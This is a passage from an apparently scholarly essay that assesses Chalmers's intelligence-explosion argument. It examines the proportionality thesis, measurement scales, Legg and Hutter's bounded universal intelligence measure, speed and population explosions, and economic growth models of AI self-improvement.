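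This argument is more substantial than the Turing comparison because it draws on a long series of improvements rather than one. But it assumes that the power to improve minds is proportional to intelligence, which is a large part of what the thesis claims. Evolution cannot support that assumption, since natural selection did not become more intelligent over time. At best, the fossils are evidence of how hard it is to increase intelligence up to the human level.

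Yudkowsky argues that we know of no reason for the difficulty of further improvement to rise sharply just above the human level. He also thinks that our poor mental arithmetic, among other failings, shows how far the brain is from a good design. These arguments are convincing against a sudden barrier at the human level but less so against a gradual decline in gains. If gains shrank slowly from 10% to 1% over thirty generations, there would be no sharp change near the human level, yet the total increase would probably fall well short of a hundredfold.

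Yudkowsky also acknowledges evidence that returns can be poor. A chess program's rating rises only linearly as its computing power grows exponentially, and the number of scientific papers grows exponentially although it is doubtful that the pace of change has risen at all. He concludes that no single law covers every kind of investment in thinking. He describes a possible future in which people build machines as intelligent as von Neumann but get much less from them than from the original, because the easy discoveries have already been made, as in Thorstad's pond analogy. The two mainly differ over what to assume where evidence is lacking. Thorstad considers sustained growth unlikely until someone supplies strong evidence for it, while Yudkowsky doubts that returns would collapse for no known reason.

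### Later defences

Philosophers' criticisms have drawn replies, but these generally defend something weaker than the proportionality thesis. *Rebooting the Singularity* explores two strategies for defending the singularity hypothesis against recent critics, where the hypothesis is that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more, treating the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

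Neither claim requires gains to stay the same size for fifty generations. Five or ten good generations could produce rapid progress and important new abilities, even if diminishing returns set in well before AI++.

In 2016 or later, Chalmers wrote on his web page *papers on AI and computation* that he thinks the argument for an intelligence explosion "holds up pretty well". The comment is undated, but it mentions the book version of the symposium, which reprinted his article in 2016. He gives no new reasons there and does not mention the proportionality thesis.

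## Is intelligence bounded, and does the answer depend on the scale?

Whether a machine's gain over its designer is 10% or 5% depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers admits that this is a difficulty. If his argument works on one measure, he says, there will almost certainly be another on which it fails, perhaps the logarithm of the first. (The logarithm used here is the power to which one must raise 10 to get a number, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of 10,000 is 4.)

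### The same machines on different scales

Suppose the designer of the first machine scores 100 and each generation scores 10% more than the last. Each generation then adds about 0.041 to the base-10 logarithm of the score. As the logarithm grows, that fixed amount is a smaller percentage of it.

| Generation | Score | Logarithm of the score | Latest gain in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 | |
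| 1 | 110 | 2.041 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 259 | 2.414 | 1.7% |
| 49 | 10,672 | 4.028 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | about 2.5 × 10⁴³ | 43.39 | 0.1% |

After 49 generations, the same machines are 107 times as intelligent as the original designer on the first scale but only about twice as intelligent on the second.

The logarithmic scale is a problem only if δ, the minimum gain per generation, is a ratio. If δ is a difference, each generation gains the same 0.041 on the logarithmic scale. A hundredfold increase on the original scale is an increase of 2 on the logarithmic one, which the machines still reach after 49 generations. Chalmers made his argument more sensitive to the choice of scale by turning δ into a ratio.

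A change of scale can also make the thesis hold. In a series with sharply diminishing returns, successive machines might score 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, approaching 120. If each machine's new score is 20 divided by the difference between 120 and its old score, the new scores are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling every generation. Seven generations after the first machine, the new score has passed 100, while the old one is still below 120.

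Chalmers's formal version of the argument does not exclude this. He says that a number measures a capacity if it is higher for one system than another exactly when the first has more of the capacity. The new scores put the machines in the same order as the old ones, so they meet this definition and also his strict-tracking condition. It follows that the scores will rise without limit, which is true, but nobody would call it an intelligence explosion.

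Any series of machines that keeps improving satisfies the thesis on some scale, because one can give each generation a score 10% higher than the last. So the thesis has very little content until someone chooses the scale for reasons independent of it.

### How much do ordinary judgements settle?

Chalmers answers that the measure has to agree well enough with our intuitive measures, so that the conclusion means what people take it to mean, that there will be AI far more intelligent than humans. He adds in passing that one might also require the numbers to reflect how much of the capacity each system has, as well as how the systems rank.

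This excludes the rescaled series that approaches 120, because hardly anyone would accept that a machine barely better than its designer is twice as intelligent. But ordinary judgements are mostly about order. People agree that a human is more intelligent than a dog and a dog more intelligent than a mouse, and may agree that the gap between a mouse and a human is much larger than that between two humans. They have no settled opinion on whether a human is ten, a hundred or a million times as intelligent as a mouse.

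Even the definition of AI++, a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, depends on the scale. "As far beyond" could refer to a difference or a ratio, and we can't tell from intuition which to use. Suppose the mouse scores 1 and the human 100. AI++ then begins at 199 if we use the difference and at 10,000 if we use the ratio. A series of systems that starts at 100 and gains 10% per generation would reach AI++ in eight generations in the first case and 49 in the second.

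IQ, the most familiar numerical scale, is little help. Testers set the average at 100 and base the other scores on how people compare with one another, so someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. In a discussion published on Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker defended IQ as a way to study differences between people but called it completely irrelevant to AI, partly because it covers only the narrow human range.

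Chalmers could state his conclusion without numbers by describing what an AI++ can do and claiming that a series of machines will reach that level within decades. Changing the scale would then not affect whether he is right. But his argument would still need a scale, because it relies on the machines' gains not shrinking, and the size of a gain depends on how intelligence is measured.

### A measure with a maximum

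Marcus Hutter's challenge starts from a definition of intelligence that he and Shane Legg developed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They found two common elements in psychologists' definitions: an individual deals with an environment it doesn't fully know, and it succeeds to some degree at a goal. They concluded that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

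To make this precise, Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

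The measure then combines the agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter cap it at 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that needs a 20-bit program counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs a 10-bit program. The weights add up to at most 1, so every agent's score Υ (upsilon) lies between 0 and 1.

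Simple environments count more because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits all four numbers and gives 58. General agents also score higher because the measure covers so many environments. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, below a crude program that only keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward.

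AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. At each step, it considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the greatest expected future reward. Nobody can build it, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Even if K were available, the remaining calculations would be far too large.

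Legg and Hutter explain that they derived their measure from an ordering Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations, so it is unsurprising that AIXI ranks first. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes AIXI's top score as a matter of definition. The limit of 1 is also a choice, because the measure is a weighted average of results that are each capped at 1. This limit doesn't show that intelligence itself is bounded, just as marking an exam out of 100 doesn't limit how much there is to know.

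But AIXI would still rank highest if one replaced Υ with a scale that goes to infinity and keeps agents in the same order. If Legg and Hutter have put agents in the right order, intelligence has a maximum on every scale that preserves it.

### From tic-tac-toe to the real world

In his commentary, Hutter first imagines a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe, where the goal is to win or at least not to lose. A program can easily learn the optimal strategy by playing against itself, and no one can play more intelligently than that. Computers in this world will never produce an intelligence explosion, however fast they become.

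Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. This is far beyond any practical computer. (Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.) So chess programs can keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it.

Hutter gives perfect chess an intelligence of 1 and supposes that at time t, for t below 1, the best program has an intelligence of t. Its intelligence then rises steadily towards 1 without exploding. On a different scale, 1/(1 − t), the same program scores 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and its score goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity but doubts that a real intelligence explosion would accompany it. He finds the original scale more plausible because a program at t + 0.001 seems only slightly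 more intelligent than one at t.

That seems right for chess played for fun, but the answer depends on the stakes. An automatic landing system that fails once in a thousand flights has a success rate of 99.9%, and one that fails once in a million has a rate of 99.9999%. These rates are almost equal, but an airline would consider the second system a thousand times better. For landing aircraft, a scale like 1/(1 − t) matches ordinary judgement better than the original one. So following intuition may lead to different scales for different tasks.

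The real world is much richer than chess, perhaps without limit, and Hutter allows that its scale of intelligence might have no upper bound. But the measure he and Legg proposed does have one, which is AIXI's score. He says that, at face value, this bound would make an intelligence explosion impossible. Real agents could approach AIXI's score without reaching it, so their scores can rise only so far, and the same may be true of their actual intelligence.

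He qualifies this by suggesting that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage on the scale might decide which of them survives or gains power. He compares this to a race in which a split second decides who takes the whole prize, though he admits that the analogy is weak. The qualification also concerns the consequences of an advantage more than intelligence itself. The winner of a close race need not be much faster than the runner-up, and the dominant agent might likewise be only slightly more intelligent than its rivals.

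Chalmers's more important qualification is that humans may be so far below the maximum that outside observers would in effect see an intelligence explosion, even though it would eventually level off.

### How far below the maximum are humans?

Hutter defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase far beyond the human level, and reserves "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in a finite time. An upper bound on intelligence rules out the singularity, but rules out the explosion only if it is fairly close to the human level. Chalmers's conclusion requires only AI++, so a bound above that level would not undermine it.

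Suppose AI++ must score a hundred times as high as the most intelligent human on Legg and Hutter's scale, where every score is below 1. If that human scores 0.5, no agent can be more than twice as intelligent, so AI++ cannot exist. AI++ is possible only if that human scores below 0.01. If machines started at 0.01 and improved by 10% per generation, they would reach 0.97 after 48 generations, and the 49th would have to score more than 1. If they started at 0.001, they would reach only about 0.1 after 49 generations, leaving room for further gains.

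Nobody knows how people would score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but found it hard to say how they would do in more complex ones. Because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, they wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as people. In 2012 Hutter suggested that people may already be nearly optimal at achieving their goals, since behaviour that once looked irrational often makes sense when one identifies the right goal, though he doubted this and could not rule it out.

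On the other side, Hutter notes that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, not simply faster. He sees no good argument that this series should stop near us, even among biological creatures. Robin Hanson's *Hutter on Singularity* is therefore accurate in calling Hutter unsure on this point, but it omits which way he leaned.

The scale itself may also be a poor guide to how much room is left for improvement. Suppose people already get the maximum reward in environments that carry 90% of the weight, but only a hundredth of the maximum in the rest. The human score is then 0.901. A machine that got the maximum reward everywhere would score 1, only 11% more, even though it did a hundred times better than people in the environments where they struggled. It would be far short of AI++ on this scale, but most people would probably call it superintelligent.

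Real weights may be less favourable to humans, because a simple environment is not always an easy one. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that is easy because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Go is simple but hard, since its rules fit in a short program but perfect play is out of reach. People may therefore be losing a lot of reward even in heavily weighted environments.

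Legg and Hutter also acknowledge that the length of the shortest program depends on the computer or programming language used to write it, and that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. A language with a single command for "play chess" would make chess a very simple environment and greatly raise Deep Blue's score. They expect the choice between simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but they had found no elegant way to remove the dependence on language.

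Hutter's argument shows that one respectable definition of intelligence has a maximum, but not whether that maximum lies above or below AI++. In his reply, Chalmers says he has little to add to Hutter's analysis and mainly discusses whether people inside or outside an explosion would notice it. He does not address the bounded measure. To distinguish speed from intelligence, he suggests separating faster hardware from better algorithms and stipulating which improvements count as intelligence. That would settle the wording, but one would still need to know how much algorithms can improve.

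Chalmers's more general answer to worries about limits is that the space of possible systems is vast. He repeated the point in a conversation with Daniel Dennett, published in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019), saying that all the humans who have ever lived occupy only a tiny corner of that space. But a vast space of systems may not contain any that are much more intelligent than humans. There are endless possible programs for playing tic-tac-toe, for example, and none is better than one that never loses. The variety of minds matters only if the problems they face leave room for much better solutions, and in that respect the real world seems more like Go than tic-tac-toe.

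### Arguing from particular capacities

Hutter says that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a proper definition of intelligence by arguing from particular capacities that go along with it. He objects that this leaves open what a society of extremely intelligent beings would be like. He asks what it would mean for outsiders to say that such a society's intelligence had exploded if the society looked like random noise to them.

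Replacing intelligence with a particular capacity, such as programming ability, does help with the choice of scale. Particular capacities often come with natural units. One can ask how many hours a programmer needs for a certain job, or how much the job costs, and an hour means the same for a person as for a machine. If each generation of machines did the same design work in 10% less time, nobody could make the improvement disappear by taking a logarithm, because people would still care about the hours. (Whether doing the same work in less time amounts to greater intelligence is another matter.)

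Focusing on a particular capacity does not avoid the problem of bounds, because that capacity may have its own limit. People have already reached the limit of skill at tic-tac-toe, and the time a job takes cannot fall below zero. Chalmers can accept a limit if it is distant enough, but he has to show that it is distant for the capacity he has chosen.

The same applies to the other capacities that are supposed to rise with it. If scientific ability, for example, has a maximum, no increase in programming ability can raise it past that point. There might be an explosion in some capacities while others hardly changed because people are already close to the limit. Chalmers accepts that it is a substantive open question which capacities would rise together.

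By 2019 Chalmers was also less reluctant to define intelligence. In the conversation that Brockman published, his working definition was the ability to fulfil one's goals across a very wide range of goals. This is almost the same as Legg and Hutter's informal definition. He did not adopt their formula, and the informal definition alone implies no upper bound. But anyone who accepts it has to say how to combine success at different goals into one number, and if success at each goal has a maximum, so does their average.

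### Human-centred measures

Dennett's commentary, *The Mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), is mostly about consciousness, and Awret describes Dennett as setting the issues about the singularity aside. According to Chalmers, Dennett's one concrete objection to the argument was that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so anthropocentric that it will distort what it is meant to measure.

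Chalmers replies that an anthropocentric measure at least captures something people care about, so an explosion on that measure would matter enormously. If there is a less anthropocentric measure that humans did not devise, the argument may also work for that one. Either way, he says, Dennett has given no reason to deny any of the premises.

This is a good defence of the conclusion's importance, but it doesn't examine the premises closely enough. The proportionality thesis compares the sizes of gains at very different levels, and a distorted scale can make equal gains look unequal. Tests that people write for people measure fine differences between individuals but reveal little about anything far above the best of them. Steadily improving machines would therefore seem to slow down as they approached the top of such a test. Dennett's objection gives us reason to doubt that we could tell whether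 the thesis is true, but no reason to think it is false.

Legg and Hutter designed their measure to avoid this problem, and say that it is in no way anthropocentric because it depends only on computation. However, nobody can calculate it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) presents a version that researchers can use in practice, and recommends the measure because it is continuous and so more informative about gradual progress than a pass-or-fail test. A test of the proportionality thesis needs this kind of scale, but we still don't know whether equal steps on it are equal steps in intelligence.

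One could also judge minds by what they achieve. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) argues that counting quantum mechanics as an impressive intellectual accomplishment is not an anthropocentric bias, because the theory gave people surprising insights into nature and led to semiconductors, and so to modern computers. These effects are real whatever one thinks of human tests, but as a scale, achievements have the same weakness as the comparison between Turing and an average person, because they also depend on what others have already discovered.

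## Can speed and numbers stand in for greater intelligence?

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would still produce some of the effects of an explosion. He went further in his reply, arguing that even if humans are already close to the best possible algorithms, much faster and more numerous systems might come very close to AI++.

The later version is hard to reconcile with Chalmers's stipulation that greater speed alone does not make a system more intelligent. AI++ is a level of intelligence, so under that stipulation, speeding up a human mind brings it no closer to AI++. The fallback makes sense only if it means that a sped-up mind could do most of what would make AI++ important.

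### The speed explosion

Chalmers credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with the argument for a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing speed. Suppose AI systems take over the design of computers and need two years of work to double a computer's speed. After the first two years the designers run twice as fast, so even without becoming more intelligent they finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on adds up to four years, by which time speed has passed every finite limit.

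Chalmers then combines the two explosions. Each machine takes two years of its own subjective time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Infinitely many generations then fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence grow beyond any limit.

As Chalmers says, physics rules out the infinite version, but his conclusion requires much less. If speed stopped increasing after ten doublings, each later generation would take about 17 hours, and the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold gain in intelligence would be complete less than a month after the four years ended.

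Speed shortens the generations without changing the size of the gains. If the gains start at 10% and halve each generation, intelligence still levels off about 21% above its starting point. Speed could do more if the gains shrank slowly enough that intelligence had no ceiling, as when each gain is 10% divided by the generation number. If speed doubled every generation, intelligence would then grow a hundredfold within four years. But that would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ doublings, and no physical computer could get that fast.

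The speed explosion also depends on a proportionality assumption, that every doubling of speed takes the same amount of work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep growing at a steady rate. If each doubling took 1.5 times as much work as the last, the whole series would take eight years instead of four. If each took twice as much work as the last, every doubling would take two years and there would be no speed explosion.

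### The Manhattan Project in one second

To show how much speed and numbers could achieve, Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what took hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project five years. He thinks such a being would be many levels beyond us. The gap might be narrower than the one between a human and a mouse, but it would be at least as wide as the one between a human and a dog. It would be wider still if hundreds of AI+ systems replaced the geniuses, a possibility that Chalmers says McDermott allows.

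Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a simulation of the whole team would have to run about 158 million times as fast as the people did to finish their work in one second. For a team of 300, a single mind doing everyone's work in turn would have to run 300 times as fast as that simulation, or about 47 billion times as fast as the people did.

A 158-million-fold speed-up is about 27 doublings. At one doubling every two years, this would take 54 years, but in Solomonoff's ideal case it would take about a second less than four years. If manufacturing each new generation of computers added six months, the total would be about seventeen and a half years, which is still within Chalmers's "decades".

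The speed of light might limit the speedup first. A signal takes roughly ten milliseconds to cross a human brain. In an emulated brain running 158 million times faster, the signal would have to cross in about 63 picoseconds, in which time light travels two centimetres. The emulation would therefore have to run on a computer the size of a grape, unless someone redesigned it to need fewer long-distance signals.

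An older objection comes from Vinge (1993), who in *Technological Singularity* distinguished "weak superhumanity", which is only faster thinking, from a stronger kind that he found hard to describe. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, used the same idea to argue that speed alone does not bring intelligence, because a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that nobody has tried the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess.

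Walsh is probably right about dogs, but people write down what they learn and build on it, so another thousand years of human research would presumably produce a great deal. Vinge has a different worry that applies to people too. He thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. Chalmers's being would live through three thousand years in ten minutes. A society that keeps adding new members might avoid this, which is one reason the fallback needs numbers as well as speed.

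### Waiting for information

Much of the Manhattan Project's work was not thinking. Its physicists planned to make a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium at another. In 1944, measurements of plutonium made in a reactor showed that this design would fail. Physicists who thought faster would still have had to wait for the reactor to make that plutonium.

Hutter imagines a society of agents in a simulated world and asks what happens when the computer running it becomes more powerful. If the extra power speeds up the agents and their surroundings equally, nothing changes for them, except that the outside world appears to slow down if they can see it.

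If the agents speed up but their environment doesn't, they can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions. But they receive less information for each hour of thought, and Hutter suspects that there may be a limit to what anyone can do with a limited amount of information. For example, it takes about 2,500 tosses to estimate how often a bent coin lands heads to within about one percentage point. At one toss per second, this takes 42 minutes however intelligent or fast the observer is, even for Chalmers's being, which would have five subjective years to think between tosses.

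Thinking faster helps much more in some subjects than in others. Mathematicians and chess players benefit most because they have all the necessary information at the start. AI design falls between these subjects and those that depend on physical experiments, because designers have to train and test their systems but can do so on computers. Faster hardware would speed up both the designers' thinking and their experiments, but if they think faster because of better software, they may have to wait for the experiments to finish.

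It is unclear how much this matters. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates with two models how well research labour can replace computing power in AI research. Labour is a good substitute in the first model but hardly a substitute at all in the second, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems.

Chalmers accepts that insiders might not notice a uniform speed explosion. He expects a real one to be uneven, so they could compare themselves with something that had not sped up, and he thinks they would notice the difference better algorithms made. His fallback hardly depends on what insiders notice, because a century of science done in an afternoon would have an enormous effect on everyone else, even if it felt like a century to the insiders.

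### Adding more minds

The other half of the fallback is a population explosion, a rapid increase in the number of AI researchers. Hutter points out that if all the extra computing power goes into new agents, each agent has only as much as before, so its own intelligence remains bounded even if algorithms improve.

The group might still become more intelligent. Ant colonies and beehives seem more intelligent than single ants and bees, but Hutter doubts that intelligence keeps increasing however large the group gets. He also sees no clear connection between the number of people involved in a decision and how intelligent it is, though he grants that larger societies can invent more in a given time.

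If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But 101 identical copies of one of these people, given the same evidence, will all give the same answer, so they will be right only 60% of the time. Copies are more useful when they divide up the work, as the Manhattan Project's scientists did.

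Dividing the work helps only if someone can do each part. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticises growth models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates how much work AI systems can do from which tasks they can do at all. If they can do half the tasks in AI research, an unlimited number of them would raise research output only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half.

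This is less of a problem for Chalmers than for someone who expects many mediocre systems to transform research. His AI+ systems are each more intelligent than any human, so they could presumably do every research task that people can. They would fail only at tasks that require more intelligence than they have. Designing AI++ could be one of those tasks, in which case no number of AI+ systems would be enough.

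### An explosion on fixed hardware

Hutter is most sceptical about a simulated world whose computing power never increases. Its inhabitants could still invent things and direct their own evolution, and their society might undergo sudden upheavals, but he finds an intelligence explosion there implausible, even with better algorithms. This conflicts with Chalmers's argument, which relies on better design and treats faster hardware only as a way to save time.

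Hutter gives little argument for this view. Fixed hardware surely limits what a mind can do, but the important question is how far away that limit is, as with his bounded measure of intelligence. Better algorithms can get a lot more out of the same machine. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But the people who found those algorithms had more and more computing power to experiment with.

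Economists now study a version of Hutter's question by asking whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more computers or human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from AI to AI research is not yet strong enough for this but seems to be getting stronger. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Accelerating progress might still fall short of AI++, but these results make "implausible" look too strong.

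### Does speed count as intelligence?

Hutter also doubts that there is a clear boundary between speed and intelligence. Many programs that have to answer by a deadline give better answers on faster hardware, because they can search further. IQ tests are timed, as Yampolskiy notes, so a faster mind would get a higher score. Hutter asks whether a program becomes more intelligent when a programmer finds a way for it to compute exactly the same answers in half the time.

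Chalmers agrees that the boundary is hard to draw and offers his one-second Manhattan Project as an example. He proposes separating faster hardware from better algorithms and stipulating which counts as greater intelligence. Hutter's program is an awkward case for this proposal because it is an algorithmic improvement that only adds speed. It might be better to compare systems allowed the same number of computing steps. Faster hardware would then make no difference, but Hutter's program would count as an improvement.

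Chalmers can choose whether speed counts as intelligence, but he has to keep to his choice throughout the argument. If he excludes speed, the being in his example is not AI++. If speed does count, the being may well qualify, but the proportionality thesis then becomes partly a claim about computer hardware, namely that a machine 10% faster than its designer can build one that is 10% faster again. His reasons for believing the thesis, such as the comparison between Turing and an average person, have no bearing on that claim.

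Speed helps with one kind of diminishing returns. If each gain in intelligence takes more work than the last, faster hardware can keep each generation from taking longer to design, but it cannot raise a ceiling on intelligence.

So fast, numerous AI+ systems could change the world about as much as people expect AI++ to, at least in fields where progress depends more on thinking than on waiting for results. The appeal to speed and numbers does not defend the proportionality thesis, though, because Chalmers designed it as a fallback in case the thesis fails.

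### Hanson's other sources of growth

Robin Hanson thought that Chalmers needed no special argument about AI, because rising IQ scores and cultural growth would lead to AI++ anyway. As Chalmers replied, IQ scores are rising too slowly for that. They would gain 90 points in 300 years. Only about one person in a billion now scores that far above the average, but a gain of that size still falls well short of AI++.

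Cultural growth is a stronger candidate. Hanson considers the abilities of a whole civilisation, much as Chalmers does when he compares one fast being with a team of hundreds. Chalmers accepts that the abilities of human communities may have grown by as much as the difference between a mouse and a human, but this took about 100,000 years. He says Hanson gives no argument for expecting that much growth again within a few centuries.

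Hanson had some grounds for expecting faster growth. Hutter quotes his estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But in the version Hutter reports, the arrival of superhuman machines causes the next jump, so the jump cannot also be a way of getting to superintelligence without them. If the machines don't cause it, one has to trust that a pattern with only two earlier jumps will repeat in time.

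## What growth models and measurements say about proportionality

Hanson's doubling times describe how fast economies have grown, but they don't explain why growth speeds up or slows down. Economists have models that do, and researchers have recently applied them to AI systems that help design their successors. In these models, whether gains keep their size depends on a number that people can try to estimate.

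### An equation for self-improvement

Many of these models use the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is some measure of how capable an AI system is, dA/dt is the rate at which A increases, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how much faster a more capable system improves.

If r = 0, ability doesn't affect the rate of improvement, and A grows linearly. If r is between 0 and 1, A grows faster than linearly, but by a smaller percentage each year. If r = 1, A grows by the same percentage every year, as in Yudkowsky's simplest version of self-improvement. If r is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and A becomes infinite at a definite time, so its graph has a vertical asymptote.

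In the table, A starts at 1 and its initial growth rate is 100% a year, compounded continuously.

| r | Years until A reaches 100 | Years until A reaches 10,000 | Vertical asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 198 | none |
| 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 | none |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | after 2 years |

The philosopher Toby Ord, who examines these models in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), is not sure anyone in the field expects A to actually become infinite. Something will presumably stop the growth first, but the equation may still describe much of the rise.

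Chalmers's argument doesn't require an asymptote. If AI++ means a hundredfold increase, all three cases in the table reach it within the "decades" he allows. But if the initial growth rate is 10% a year instead of 100%, they take 180, 46 and 18 years.

### When research produces more researchers

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 that gives r a more definite meaning. With the letters slightly changed, its central equation is

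dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and c reflects how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ = 0.5, twice as many researchers make only 1.41 times as much progress. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β = 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that a given number of researchers can achieve.

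If the number of researchers is fixed, percentage growth falls whenever β is above zero. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown.

AI could increase the number of researchers much faster. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that A measures their efficiency, meaning how much research they can do with a given amount of computing power. The AI workforce is then the total computing power C multiplied by A. Ord puts C × A in place of L, which gives

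dA/dt = c × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the earlier equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so r is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, then r = 0.5. When efficiency doubles, so does the AI workforce, but because of duplication, research progress increases only by a factor of 1.41. Ideas are now twice as hard to find, so percentage growth falls to about 71% of its previous level. If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.3, then r = 1.5. Doubling the workforce then increases research progress by a factor of 1.74, while ideas become only 1.23 times as hard to find, so percentage growth rises by about 41%.

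Thorstad observes that ideas get harder to find, which in this model means β is above zero. That alone wouldn't prevent an explosion, because β would have to be at least as large as λ.

### Growth over time and gains per generation

Chalmers's induction is over generations, whereas r describes growth over time. The two match if every generation takes equally long. For example, a constant gain of 10% per generation, with one generation a year, is exponential growth, so r = 1.

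An estimate of r does not directly test the proportionality thesis, because it combines the size of the gains with the time they take. If each generation is 10% better than the last but takes 10% longer to build, ability rises in a straight line, so r = 0, even though the thesis holds at every step. If each generation instead adds the same number of points, which is a shrinking percentage, but takes half as long to build as the one before, ability becomes infinite in a finite time, even though the thesis is false for any fixed percentage.

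Ord separates the two by modelling improvement as a series of steps, each with its own generation time. He proves that ability has a vertical asymptote exactly when it eventually exceeds every level and the generation times add up to a finite total. Solomonoff's speed explosion meets the second condition, because its generation times add up to four years. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also approach zero, but their sum grows without limit.

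If generation time stops falling, the total gain in any finite period is finite, however large each gain is. For example, if every generation takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and 52 finite gains add up to a finite total.

Ord thinks there is very probably a minimum generation time. Developing new chipmaking technology takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the code that surrounds it in seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened the generation time, become exponential, at a fast rate, once the generation time reached its minimum, and level off as ability approached a ceiling.

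Chalmers holds that a minimum generation time matters only if it is long. Forty-nine successive gains of 10% would take less than a year if each took a week, and about 25 years if each took six months.

The step model also makes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite look much more likely. With dA/dt = kA^r, growth that is faster than exponential always leads to an asymptote, but Ord points out that with dA/dt = A ln A it does not. If A starts at 10, it passes 500 after one unit of time, 20 million after two and 10²⁰ after three, but it is never infinite. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of that number because they learned a little from one another. In a continuous model, this case occupies a narrow zone between exponential growth and an asymptote, but in a step model, growth of this general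 kind is the normal result whenever the yearly percentage growth keeps rising and the generation time cannot approach zero.

### Efficiency and capability

In the version of Jones's model with AI researchers, A measures efficiency. Doubling A provides twice as many AI researchers of the same quality, so Ord says the model describes an efficiency or labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He calls it something of a lower bound, since the systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But he doubts that unlimited computing power would make current types of AI better than people at everything. Much recent progress came from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and performance might level off where no such check exists.

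A value of r above 1 would therefore support Chalmers's fallback argument about speed and numbers more directly than his proportionality thesis. It would show that fixed hardware could support a rapidly growing number of researchers, but those researchers might never be able to design anything much more intelligent than themselves.

Tadepalli's October 2026 model fills part of this gap. In it, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. The number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

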